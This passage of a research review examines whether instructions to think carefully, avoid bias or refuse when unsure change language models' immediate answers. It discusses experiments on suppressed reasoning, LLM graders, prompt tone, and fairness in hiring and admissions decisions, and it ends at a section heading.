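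Lei, Lin and colleagues studied this behavior systematically in *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026). They tested Qwen3 models in three sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash on six benchmarks, two each of yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended math questions. They split each reply into the final answer and the text before it, and measured that text in three ways.

The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of replies that contain a readable answer and nothing else of substance. Question–Pre-answer Relevance measures how closely the extra text relates to the question. A separate model turns the question *Q* and the text *T* into lists of numbers, φ(*Q*) and φ(*T*), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no text. A paraphrase of the question can score highly, so a third measure, the Explicit Inference Rate, gives the share of replies in which GPT-5.5,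 acting as a judge, found a step of reasoning such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Five people labeled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with the judge 98.8 percent of the time on average.

They compared six modes. The first left the model's thinking mode on, and the second switched it off without further instructions. The other four also switched it off and added something:

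- the instruction "Think step by step";
- a soft restriction, which allowed a very short lead-in but no explanation;
- a strict one, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning";
- a prefill that began the reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket.

For Gemini, the researchers could only reduce thinking to a minimum, and they used the prefill only with the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

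Switching thinking off removed visible reasoning from most yes/no replies but from almost none of the open-ended ones. The strict instruction removed much of the visible reasoning that remained.

| Question type | Replies with explicit inference, thinking off | The same, with the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

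Lei and colleagues found that changing a question's format affected how often Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing, even when the content stayed the same. They rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and tested the model with thinking off. Explicit reasoning appeared in 87 percent of replies to the multiple-choice versions, with 77.8 percent accuracy. When the question instead proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, 37 percent of replies contained reasoning and accuracy was 78.9 percent. With no options, 90 percent contained reasoning, but accuracy was only 52.6 percent. A yes/no format thus considerably reduces written reasoning but doesn't eliminate it in problems that call for calculation.

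Among the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, the strict instruction raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40 percent. The models' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. These averages include both models that obeyed the instruction and models that did not, as the GSM8K results show.

| Model | Answer-only replies under the strict instruction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
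|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 |

The two models that ignored the ban lost nothing, and the three that followed it lost between 23 and 49 points. The average loss of 15 points therefore understates the effect of answering immediately.

For the four models that received the prefill, average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8 percent with thinking off to 32.8 percent with the prefill. It fell from 77.7 to 59.9 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 83.9 to 74.7 percent on yes/no questions. Formatting failures caused some of the drop. About a third of DeepSeek's replies had an empty, unclosed or unreadable first answer, which the researchers counted as wrong. The Qwen models had almost no such failures, yet none got more than 41 percent of the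 open-ended questions right.

Even the prefill did not always stop the reasoning. In one reply, Qwen3-235B wrote the whole calculation, "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160", inside the brackets meant for the answer. In another, it answered yes, compared the size of a crab with that of a mattress, and corrected its answer to no. The researchers scored only the first answer. Scoring the last one would have given the model credit for reasoning it wrote after first answering.

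### When "think step by step" gets around the format

Yes/no accuracy stayed at around 85 percent with thinking off, with the soft restriction and with the strict one. Most yes/no replies were already bare answers before the strict instruction, so it had little reasoning to remove. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that yes/no questions don't benefit from written reasoning. A comparison with the modes that encourage reasoning gives a different result for StrategyQA.

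| Model | Strict instruction | Thinking off | Thinking off, "Think step by step" | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 64.9% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% |

"Think step by step" raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points in models whose thinking mode was off, but the models did their reasoning in the visible reply, which this mode did not forbid. Without the instruction, between 69 and 100 percent of replies contained only the answer, depending on the model, while with it at most 6 percent did. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that the instruction improved the models' unwritten reasoning.

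The extra text didn't help on BoolQ, the other yes/no benchmark, which supplies a passage with each question. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the two smaller models and by 3.1 points in the largest, although all three now explained most of their answers. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions even with "Think step by step" in the prompt, so the instruction doesn't always produce written steps when the format allows them.

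Tang and colleagues created the same effect deliberately. They kept the user's request for only the final answer but added a system prompt telling the model to apologize for not giving a simple reply and then analyze the question step by step. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47 to 91 percent for Llama and from 42 to 95 percent for Qwen. In an experiment on direct answers, the same scores would look like evidence that an instruction to deliberate greatly improves accuracy without written reasoning.

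Discarding the replies that contain reasoning would not solve the problem, because models may write steps mainly on the questions that need them. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B answered 95.5 percent of the humanities questions in MMLU without written reasoning, but only 36.4 percent of the science and mathematics questions. The remaining replies would come disproportionately from one kind of question, and the mix could change with the instruction. A fairer test keeps the questions the same and leaves no room for reasoning under any prompt, for example by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply.

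## Experiments that change only the wording of the instruction

In one experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, a researcher kept the questions the same, left no room for reasoning, and varied how the prompt described the space before the answer. The model had to give immediate answers to 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them from middle-school contests. It saw ten examples of the format, and each reply began with the prefilled text "Answer:". In the standard version, a count from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, and the researcher told the model that the count was there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering".

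Accuracy was 45.2 percent without the count and 51.1 percent with it. A reader suggested that the explanation might have caused the increase, because the model could take it as a sign that someone expected a correct answer. The researcher then tried three more prompts. One dropped the explanation, one called the numbers a distraction, and one kept the explanation but left out the count it promised.

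| Count present? | What the prompt said about it | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 907 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 45.2% | 410 |
| No | It gives extra space | 45.8% | 415 |
| Yes | Nothing | 50.4% | 457 |
| Yes | It gives extra space | 51.1% | 463 |
| Yes | It is a distraction | 51.1% | 463 |

The model solved about 5 more problems with the false promise and about 47 more with the unexplained count. Describing the count added another 6, whether the prompt called it helpful or distracting. Differences of 5 or 6 problems could easily be due to chance. For the gain of 53, the researcher's significance test gave p = 4 × 10⁻⁷, which implies a standard error of about 10 problems. If the other comparisons are equally noisy, the experiment could easily have missed a real wording effect of 20 problems, or about two percentage points.

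Leaked reasoning is unlikely to explain any of these scores, because the model had to begin with its answer. The false promise also shows that lengthening the prompt by one sentence had little effect by itself. However, its wording ("After the problem, there will be...") suggests that it came before the problem, where its tokens could not serve as working space.

The experiment did not test an instruction to deliberate. The sentence told the model it would have space but did not ask it to take care, so "think carefully" or "check your answer" might have a different effect. The answers were also numbers, so they could not show a change in the model's tendency to say yes.

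### Evaluation steps with a score-only answer

Since at least 2023, researchers who use language models to grade texts have given the models detailed instructions but asked for only a score. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They first had the model write a list of evaluation steps based on the task and the criteria, then put this list in the prompt for every summary. For coherence, the steps are to read the article "carefully" and identify its key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.

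The prompt ends with a form that accepts "scores ONLY". Liu and colleagues call the list a chain of thought, but the model writes none of it while grading. In another of their prompts, for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is, the last step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form has no place for an explanation.

Whole-number scores produce many ties, so Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability:

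score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4, the summary gets 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they were estimated from 20 sampled answers.

They compared the results with human ratings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is closer to a measure of discrimination than accuracy is, because adding half a point to every score would not change the order.

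The average correlation was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. It fell to 0.479 when the researchers also removed the task description and the criteria and asked only for a score from 1 to 5. The steps raised the correlation slightly on all four qualities, and most on fluency, from 0.483 to 0.506.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, could not reproduce the published correlations even from the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released. They also found that the released fluency results came from a prompt without the steps, which casts doubt on the largest of the four gains. The fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, although the human raters had used 1 to 5.

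Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. On the news summaries, the steps raised the correlation for three qualities and lowered it for fluency, and all four changes were statistically significant. On chatbot replies, the steps barely changed the correlation for three qualities. For the fourth, whether the reply used the facts supplied, the correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.311.

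The steps came before the article and the summary in the prompt, so the model could not use the steps' token positions to judge either text. Leaked reasoning is also unlikely, since the replies were mostly bare numbers. Any benefit probably came from the content of the steps. "Check if the summary covers the main topic" specifies what to look for, unlike "think carefully". Chiang and Lee observed that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria, which may be why the steps helped inconsistently.

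Changes of this size could come from prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's results to change with small differences in wording or layout. The steps raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450. When Chiang and Lee added an introduction that cast the model as a human annotator, the correlation fell to 0.308. Neither study included a control that replaced the steps with equally long but uninformative text.

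### Asking for an explanation after the score

Chiang and Lee also varied what the model could write. In one version, they replaced the score-only form with a scale and a question such as "How coherent is the summary?", and left the reply unrestricted. In another, they asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and in a third, for an analysis followed by a rating. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the model's ratings and human ratings of the news summaries.

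| Requested output | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score only, with steps in the prompt | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Unrestricted reply | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Written reasoning could affect the rating only in the last version. When the rating comes first and the software stops the model after the number, the output looks the same as a score-only reply. Asking for a rating and then an explanation still gave higher correlations than the score-only prompt on all four qualities, and on all four for the chatbot replies. This is some of the best evidence that wording can improve a judgement without written reasoning before it.

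Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that must explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such a rating is more likely to match a human's. If they are right, a deliberation instruction such as "Be ready to justify your answer" might improve a one-word verdict in a similar way, even if the model never has to justify it.

The unrestricted replies make this explanation less convincing. The prompt did not ask for reasons, and most of the replies contained just a number, as the score-only replies did. But their correlations were higher than with the score-only prompt on seven of the eight qualities across the two datasets. Asking for an explanation after the rating raised the correlation on four qualities and lowered it on four, compared with the unrestricted version. Much of the advantage over the score-only prompt may therefore have come from replacing a form with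 a question.

The scoring method is another possible explanation. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 sampled ratings for each text. If a prompt makes the model choose 3 nearly every time, the averages bunch together and the correlation falls, even if the model distinguishes the texts just as well internally. Liu and colleagues had noticed that a single digit often dominates the ratings, and lowering the temperature makes the most common digit more dominant. When Chiang and Lee lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with the score-only form and the steps, but only from 0.557 to 0.548 when an explanation followed the rating. This would be expected if the score-only form had made the ratings too uniform, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

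These results come from a single model that is now more than three years old. A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that vary such instructions while restricting a grading model to a score, although researchers still use such prompts. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses one to rate chatbot replies. Its first two steps are to read the criteria and the conversation carefully, and its third is to assign a score from 1 to 5. Unlike the original steps for coherence, these give almost no guidance on what to look for. The paper does not test whether the steps help.

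### "Read the question again"

An instruction to read something twice is close to an instruction to think twice, but experimenters usually also repeat the text. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) added the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. They also tested a second copy without those words, so the effect of the instruction can be separated from that of the repetition. The table shows ChatGPT's results on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K.

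| Prompt | Correct answers | The same, with "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Question once | 1,026 (77.79%) | 1,039 (78.77%) |
| Question twice | 1,030 (78.09%) | 1,047 (79.38%) |
| Question twice, with "Read the question again" | 1,048 (79.45%) | 1,063 (80.59%) |

Repeating the question alone raised the score by 4 or 8 problems, and adding the instruction raised it by another 18 or 16. The larger gain from the instruction could be chance, because a single score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 15 problems. The instruction may also have prevented a misunderstanding. Two copies of a question without comment look like two questions, and the wording makes clear that there is only one.

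More importantly, the model could reason in writing, because Xu and colleagues asked for the final number at the end of the response and put no limit on what came before it. They report that ChatGPT wrote out steps on some datasets even when the prompt did not request them. It probably did so on GSM8K, where the older model text-davinci-003 scored only 19.48 percent with the same basic prompt. The re-reading instruction could therefore have worked by changing the written reasoning. In a related analysis, Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations reused more of the question's wording when the prompt included this instruction.

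ChatGPT did answer directly on two other tests. One asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone, and the other asked for a date. Adding both the instruction and the second copy raised the number of correct answers from 260 to 286 out of 500 on the coin questions, and from 175 to 177 out of 369 on the dates. Xu and colleagues did not test the two additions separately here. The coin questions take a yes or no, and both scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain could come from a change in the model's bias toward one of the words.

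*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers told the models not to reason. Introducing the second copy of the prompt with "Let me repeat that:" worked about as well as repeating the prompt without comment on most tasks and models. Repetition did not make the outputs longer, so its benefit is unlikely to come from leaked reasoning. Prompt length doesn't explain the benefit either, since padding prompts with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy. For these models, the benefit seems to come from the repeated content rather than the phrase that introduces it. Still, "let me repeat that" only announces a repetition, whereas "read the question again" tells the model to do something.

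### Threats, praise and "try to focus"

A short search found no published experiment that compares "think carefully" or "double-check your answer" with a neutral sentence of the same length while restricting the output to the answer. The closest experiments are about tone, and a few of their prompts include a request for effort.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked models multiple-choice questions in seven tones and told them to respond with only the letter of the correct answer. They tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and ran each combination ten times. The neutral version had no added sentence, while the others put sentences before the question. The rude ones included "Try to focus and try to answer this question" alongside insults such as "I doubt you can even solve this". The flattering ones praised the model's wisdom, and the threatening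 ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Neutral | Rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.5% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence because it does not produce hidden reasoning before replying. Threats lowered its score by about 12 questions out of 570, and no other tone made a statistically significant difference. Rude prompts lowered it by about 2 questions. Since "try to focus" was only one of several rude variants, the experiment can't isolate its effect. If telling GPT-4o to focus helped at all, the benefit was too small to show in the average for that tone.

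The changes in the other models are harder to interpret because both GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason in hidden text before they reply. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by about 63 questions and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7 or 8. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may change how much a model reasons. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times differed by as much as 40 percent between tones. A model that always produced a single letter with no reasoning should take roughly the same time whatever the tone, although delays on the provider's servers could also cause such differences.

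A later experiment confirms that tone can affect how much a model writes. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, told the same four models to show their reasoning on 570 MMLU questions. GPT-5-nano's average output ranged from 1,199 tokens with a rude prompt to 1,379 with a very polite one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's averages ranged from 1,222 to 2,195 tokens. When allowed to reason in its output, GPT-5-nano scored 86.9 percent with a threatening prompt and 86.4 percent with the neutral one, so the large loss from the letter-only experiment did not recur. The threat was also worded differently, which may have contributed to the change.

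The prompts in the letter-only experiment also differed in length. The neutral prompt had nothing before the question, while the flattering and threatening ones had up to several sentences. Any irrelevant text of that length might have lowered the scores. In their later experiment, Kumar and Dobariya gave every tone, including the neutral one, an introduction of 18 to 25 words.

The significance tests also show less than they seem to. For three of the four models, Dobariya and Kumar compared average scores across ten runs on the same 570 questions. A significant result therefore means that the difference would probably recur on those questions, but it doesn't show that the difference would hold for new ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose answers did not vary between runs, they compared the tones question by question, which is a better basis for generalizing. The losses from flattery and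 threats were also significant for that model.

Such findings can easily change when a test is repeated. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), an earlier short paper with the same main title, tested GPT-4o on 50 questions with letter-only answers. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8 percent for very polite prompts to 84.8 percent for very rude ones, a difference of only two questions but highly significant across ten runs. When the researchers repeated the 50-question test in February 2026, very polite prompts scored 82.2 percent and very rude ones 82.6 percent, and the neutral prompt fell from the middle of the range to the bottom. On the 570 questions, GPT-4o scored 81.0 percent with very polite prompts, 81.2 percent with very rude ones and 81.3 percent with no added sentence.

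## Experiments with fairness and caution instructions

"Think twice" is a request for effort and doesn't set a standard of judgement. "Do not discriminate" specifies something that should not affect the answer, and "if unsure, refuse" sets a default for doubtful cases. Researchers have tested the latter two kinds of instruction on direct answers far more often than requests for effort. In several experiments they measured the probability of the first token, so the model could not write out any reasoning before answering. These instructions clearly change direct answers, but often more crudely than their wording suggests.

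### An instruction with and without written reasoning

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested dialogue models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters in three conditions. The first used only a question. The second added an instruction such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The third kept the instruction and let the model write up to 256 tokens about how to avoid bias before it answered. In the first two conditions, a prefill such as "The answer is" forced the model to answer immediately, so comparing these two conditions isolates the effect of the instruction.

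One of the tests was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version contains no clue, so the right answer is "Can't be determined". A clear-cut version adds a sentence that settles the matter. For the ambiguous questions, the bias score works out as

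bias score = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

Without an instruction, the score stayed near 0 in models below 22 billion parameters and reached about 0.20 in larger ones. In the largest model, the instruction alone lowered the score by about 43 percent, and the instruction with written reasoning lowered it by about 84 percent, so roughly half of the full reduction required no written reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to lower the score when instructed appears at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold.

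In another test, models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." Without an instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in the occupation. The researchers then stated a target in the prompt, such as a 90 percent chance of a female pronoun. The largest model's correlation rose to nearly 1, although it had to choose the pronoun immediately. A model can evidently use a number from the instruction in a single pass.

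In the last test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. The instruction required recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student". Without it, the 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. With it, the model was about 5 points more likely to admit Black students, whereas a model that disregarded race would show no gap.

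The result also depended on how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of replies) the model had received. With the same instruction, the largest model went from a gap of 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to 10 points in their favor after 1,000, crossing zero at about 600. The instruction may have pushed the model's answers in one direction, by an amount that depended on training, and happened to cancel the original bias at one point.

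### How a bias score can fall without better judgement

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous BBQ questions and names the stereotyped person 30 times, the other person 10 times and nobody 60 times. Its bias score is 0.20. If an instruction makes it more reluctant to name anyone, the numbers might become 15, 5 and 80, for a score of 0.10. The score has halved only because the model names someone less often. When it does name someone, it still picks the stereotyped person three times out of four.

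The clear-cut questions can reveal such a shift, because a model that is more reluctant to name anyone will get more of them wrong. Ganguli and colleagues found high accuracy on these questions in every condition, but it was highest with no instruction and lowest with both the instruction and written reasoning. This suggests that a threshold shift explains at least part of the improvement.

Later work found larger drawbacks. According to *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), models with debiasing prompts often answered "Unknown" even when the context settled the question, so their bias scores made their judgement look better than it was. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that such prompts raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on clear-cut ones. The same trade-off can occur without any instruction. In *Prompting GPT-3 To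 Be Reliable* (2022), GPT-3 saw only example questions with neutral answers and copied the pattern, giving the neutral answer every time and so getting an extremely low bias score.

### Yes/no decisions about people

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Claude 2.0 no "Unknown" option. They wrote 70 hypothetical decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and varied the person's age, gender and race to make 9,450 prompts. They prefilled the model's answer up to the point where it had to write "yes" or "no". These two words received more than 99 percent of the probability on average, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 barely changed the scores.

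For each prompt, the researchers calculated the log-odds of a favorable answer:

*s* = ln[*p*(yes) / *p*(no)].

They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic changed *s* compared with a 60-year-old white man. This change is the discrimination score. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of +1 would raise a 50 percent probability to 73 percent. Claude 2.0 tended to favor women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disfavor people over 60.

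The researchers tried ten additions to the prompt, and only two of them let the model write before deciding.

| Addition to the prompt | Could the model write first? |
|---|---|
| It is "really" important that demographics have no influence (three versions, with one, two or four "really"s) | No |
| The user does not support affirmative action | No |
| Discrimination would have legal consequences | No |
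| Protected characteristics are illegal to consider, so imagine a profile without them | No |
| The two preceding lines combined | No |
| Make sure the answer is unbiased | No |
| Think about how to avoid bias | Yes |
| The same, with a warning about the model's own biases | Yes |

Tamkin and colleagues describe the legal warning, the request to imagine a redacted profile, and the combination of the two as especially effective. None of these let the model write out reasoning before answering. With either the legal warning or the redaction request, the average discrimination score was about 0.15, and the decisions correlated at about 92 percent with the original ones.

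It is unclear how much the mention of the law contributed, because the legal warning also included the sentence with two "really"s and specified that favoring disadvantaged groups counted as discrimination too. This more exact standard may have helped as much as the threat. All these lines came after the description of the person, so the model could also draw on the whole case while processing their tokens.

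The instructions must have lowered the scores by reducing the influence of age, race and gender on *s*, because a uniform shift toward "yes" would add the same amount to *s* for every group and leave the differences unchanged. But that influence could also shrink if all the model's answers became less decisive. Halving every value of *s*, for example, would halve the discrimination score, while the old and new values would still correlate perfectly. The 92 percent correlation therefore does not show that the model removed only the influence of age, race and gender.

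Changes in style had effects of similar size. Rewriting the cases as formal bulleted lists reduced the bias. An emotional rewrite increased it, even though it included pleas such as "This choice is incredibly important", which resemble a request for effort. The emotional rewrite changed much else in the text, so it does not test the effect of such a request, but it does show that a bias score can change considerably for reasons unrelated to a fairness rule.

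### Comparison with a model that cannot see race or gender

A model told to ignore race and gender should ideally give the answer it would give without that information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) obtained those answers by deleting race and gender from 65 scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues. They then measured how far apart the log-odds of "yes" were for the full and redacted texts.

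| Instruction with the full text | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the target. For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 means odds that differ by a factof about 4, and 2.48 means a factor of about 12. Yet the instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, which a discrimination score measures. Both can happen because an equal shift in all groups adds to the distance without changing the differences between them. Qwen did become more likely to say yes with all three instructions, and GPT-4.1 did with the instruction to ignore race and gender.

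The instruction to work out a hypothetical answer asked for the most thought and had the worst result. Christian and Mazor also put a redacted version of the scenario into the conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The differences between groups were then no longer statistically detectable, but the average distances were still 3.81 and 7.25. Only sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model guarantees a blinded answer.

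### Realistic hiring cases and an instruction to double-check

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked seven models whether to interview job applicants and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They used real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt contained one of four fairness instructions. In a simple version of the task, the average gap between Black and White applicants was below 2 percentage points in every model. When the researchers added a description of the job and culture at Meta, the gap grew to as much as 12 points, always in favor of Black applicants.

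One of the four instructions is close to a deliberation instruction: "Always double-check your assessment for hidden assumptions," followed by a request to verify that any requirement the applicant lacks is necessary. The others are a short reminder of the law, the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues with a few changes, and a long statement of fairness principles. The table gives the share of applicants accepted with the Meta description and, in brackets, the gap in favor of Black applicants in percentage points.

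| Model | Legal reminder | Legal warning | "Double-check" | Fairness principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% (11.3) | 66% (7.1) | 82% (7.5) | 64% (9.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% (6.2) | 48% (10.8) | 43% (5.4) | 43% (11.3) |
| GPT-4o | 62% (1.3) | 61% (7.1) | 61% (9.6) | 53% (8.3) |
| Gemma-2 27B | 83% (3.5) | 83% (1.8) | 72% (0.4) | 80% (2.8) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 50% (12.6) | 66% (9.9) | 42% (7.2) | 57% (11.5) |
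| Gemma-3 27B | 84% (4.5) | 83% (4.1) | 82% (4.1) | 84% (2.8) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% (14.4) | 32% (4.1) | 43% (14.9) | 46% (13.0) |

Averaged over the seven models, the gap was 7.0 points with the instruction to double-check and between 6.4 and 8.5 with the other instructions, so asking for a check was no more effective against bias than stating a rule. The instruction to double-check also changed how many applicants the models accepted, but in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted far more applicants with it than with any other instruction, while Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 12B accepted fewer. The résumés had no correct verdicts, so these results don't measure whether the models became better at recognizing qualified applicants.

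The gap grew partly because the setting was stricter. When a model accepts nearly everyone, even a strong preference can produce only a small gap in acceptance rates. Mistral accepted about 87 percent of applicants in the simple version and 40 percent with the Meta description, and its average gap rose almost sixfold, from 2.0 to 11.6 percentage points. Realistic detail also made the bias worse when measured by odds, but by less. Black applicants' odds of acceptance were about 1.2 times those of White applicants in the simple version and 1.6 times with the description.

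All conditions included a fairness instruction, so the experiment cannot show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instruction came before the job description and the résumé, unlike the lines in the Claude 2.0 experiment, and that placement might partly explain why the instruction was weak.

Written reasoning did not reliably remove the gaps either. When the three commercial systems wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, their average gap fell from 7–9 points to 0–4, although that test used an older Claude model. The gap rose again to 5–8 points when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent of applicants. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks got more reliable results in the four open models, where they kept the gaps below 2.5 points by editing the activations that carried information about race and gender. The unedited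 models had evidently kept using that information despite the instruction.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest test is in *RupeeBias* (2026), which examines economic guidance for people in India. Adding a fairness instruction usually reduced the differences in salary estimates between demographic groups. But it made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.2 in English, and it increased the bias of GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. These answers were amounts of money, so the instruction might affect yes-or-no answers differently.

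The direction of the original bias also varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, whereas newer models showed no racial gap or favored Black applicants by up to 3.01 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that five older models gave salary estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for male versions of a résumé, partly because the versions also used different adjectives. If a fairness instruction only pushes answers toward a disadvantaged group, it will reduce the bias of some models and increase that of others.

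### Defaults for doubtful cases

Caution instructions are easier to evaluate because the test cases have correct answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose study of free-text refusals appeared earlier, also varied how precisely each system prompt stated its rule. Vague prompts named only a priority, such as safety. Explicit prompts added conditions, and the most detailed also set a default, such as refusing when unsure.

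| Prompt | Criterion c | Discrimination d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a default | 0.363 | 2.41 |

The fall in the criterion means that the models refused more readily, while the differences in d′ were not statistically significant. With the vague prompt, a model with these average values would refuse about 75 percent of unsafe requests and 4.6 percent of safe ones. With the default prompt, the lower threshold would raise those rates to about 80 and 5.8 percent.

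A lower threshold can still be the right response to an instruction. In *Represented but misread*, models judged whether AI had written a text, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. If that share rises from 20 to 80 percent, the prior odds rise from 1/4 to 4, and the log-odds of "AI" should increase by ln 16, or about 2.77. The models' threshold for answering "AI" fell in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, it did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Most base models adjusted too little for the stated share, and after post-training, five of six model families adjusted too much.

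### Following a rule as a thin form of deliberation

Someone who favors deliberation instructions could object that applying a stated rule is already a kind of deliberation. To avoid stereotypes, a model has to detect that a case invites one and make the stereotyped answer less likely. Ganguli and colleagues did not define bias in their prompts, so the models had to rely on a concept learned in training. In the pronoun test, the largest model turned a stated percentage into a matching probability. This is consistent with the theory of transformers, since an instruction can determine which computation a single pass performs.

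These results count as deliberation if deliberation only requires that a stated consideration affect the choice. They are weaker evidence of it if the model must also apply the consideration correctly. A model that disregarded race would change only the answers that race had influenced, and only by the amount of that influence. Instead, the law school decisions shifted too far, and the answers in the blinding experiment moved away from their target. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches a similarly skeptical conclusion from models' behavior and internal states, even when models write out their reasoning or receive outside feedback.

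A stricter definition of deliberation would require the model to form a provisional verdict, check it and revise it if necessary. "Double-check your assessment" is a request for this. The hiring experiment recorded only the final yes or no, so it could not distinguish a model that had checked its verdict from one that had merely become more lenient or strict.

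## Experiments with extra tokens that carry no reasoning

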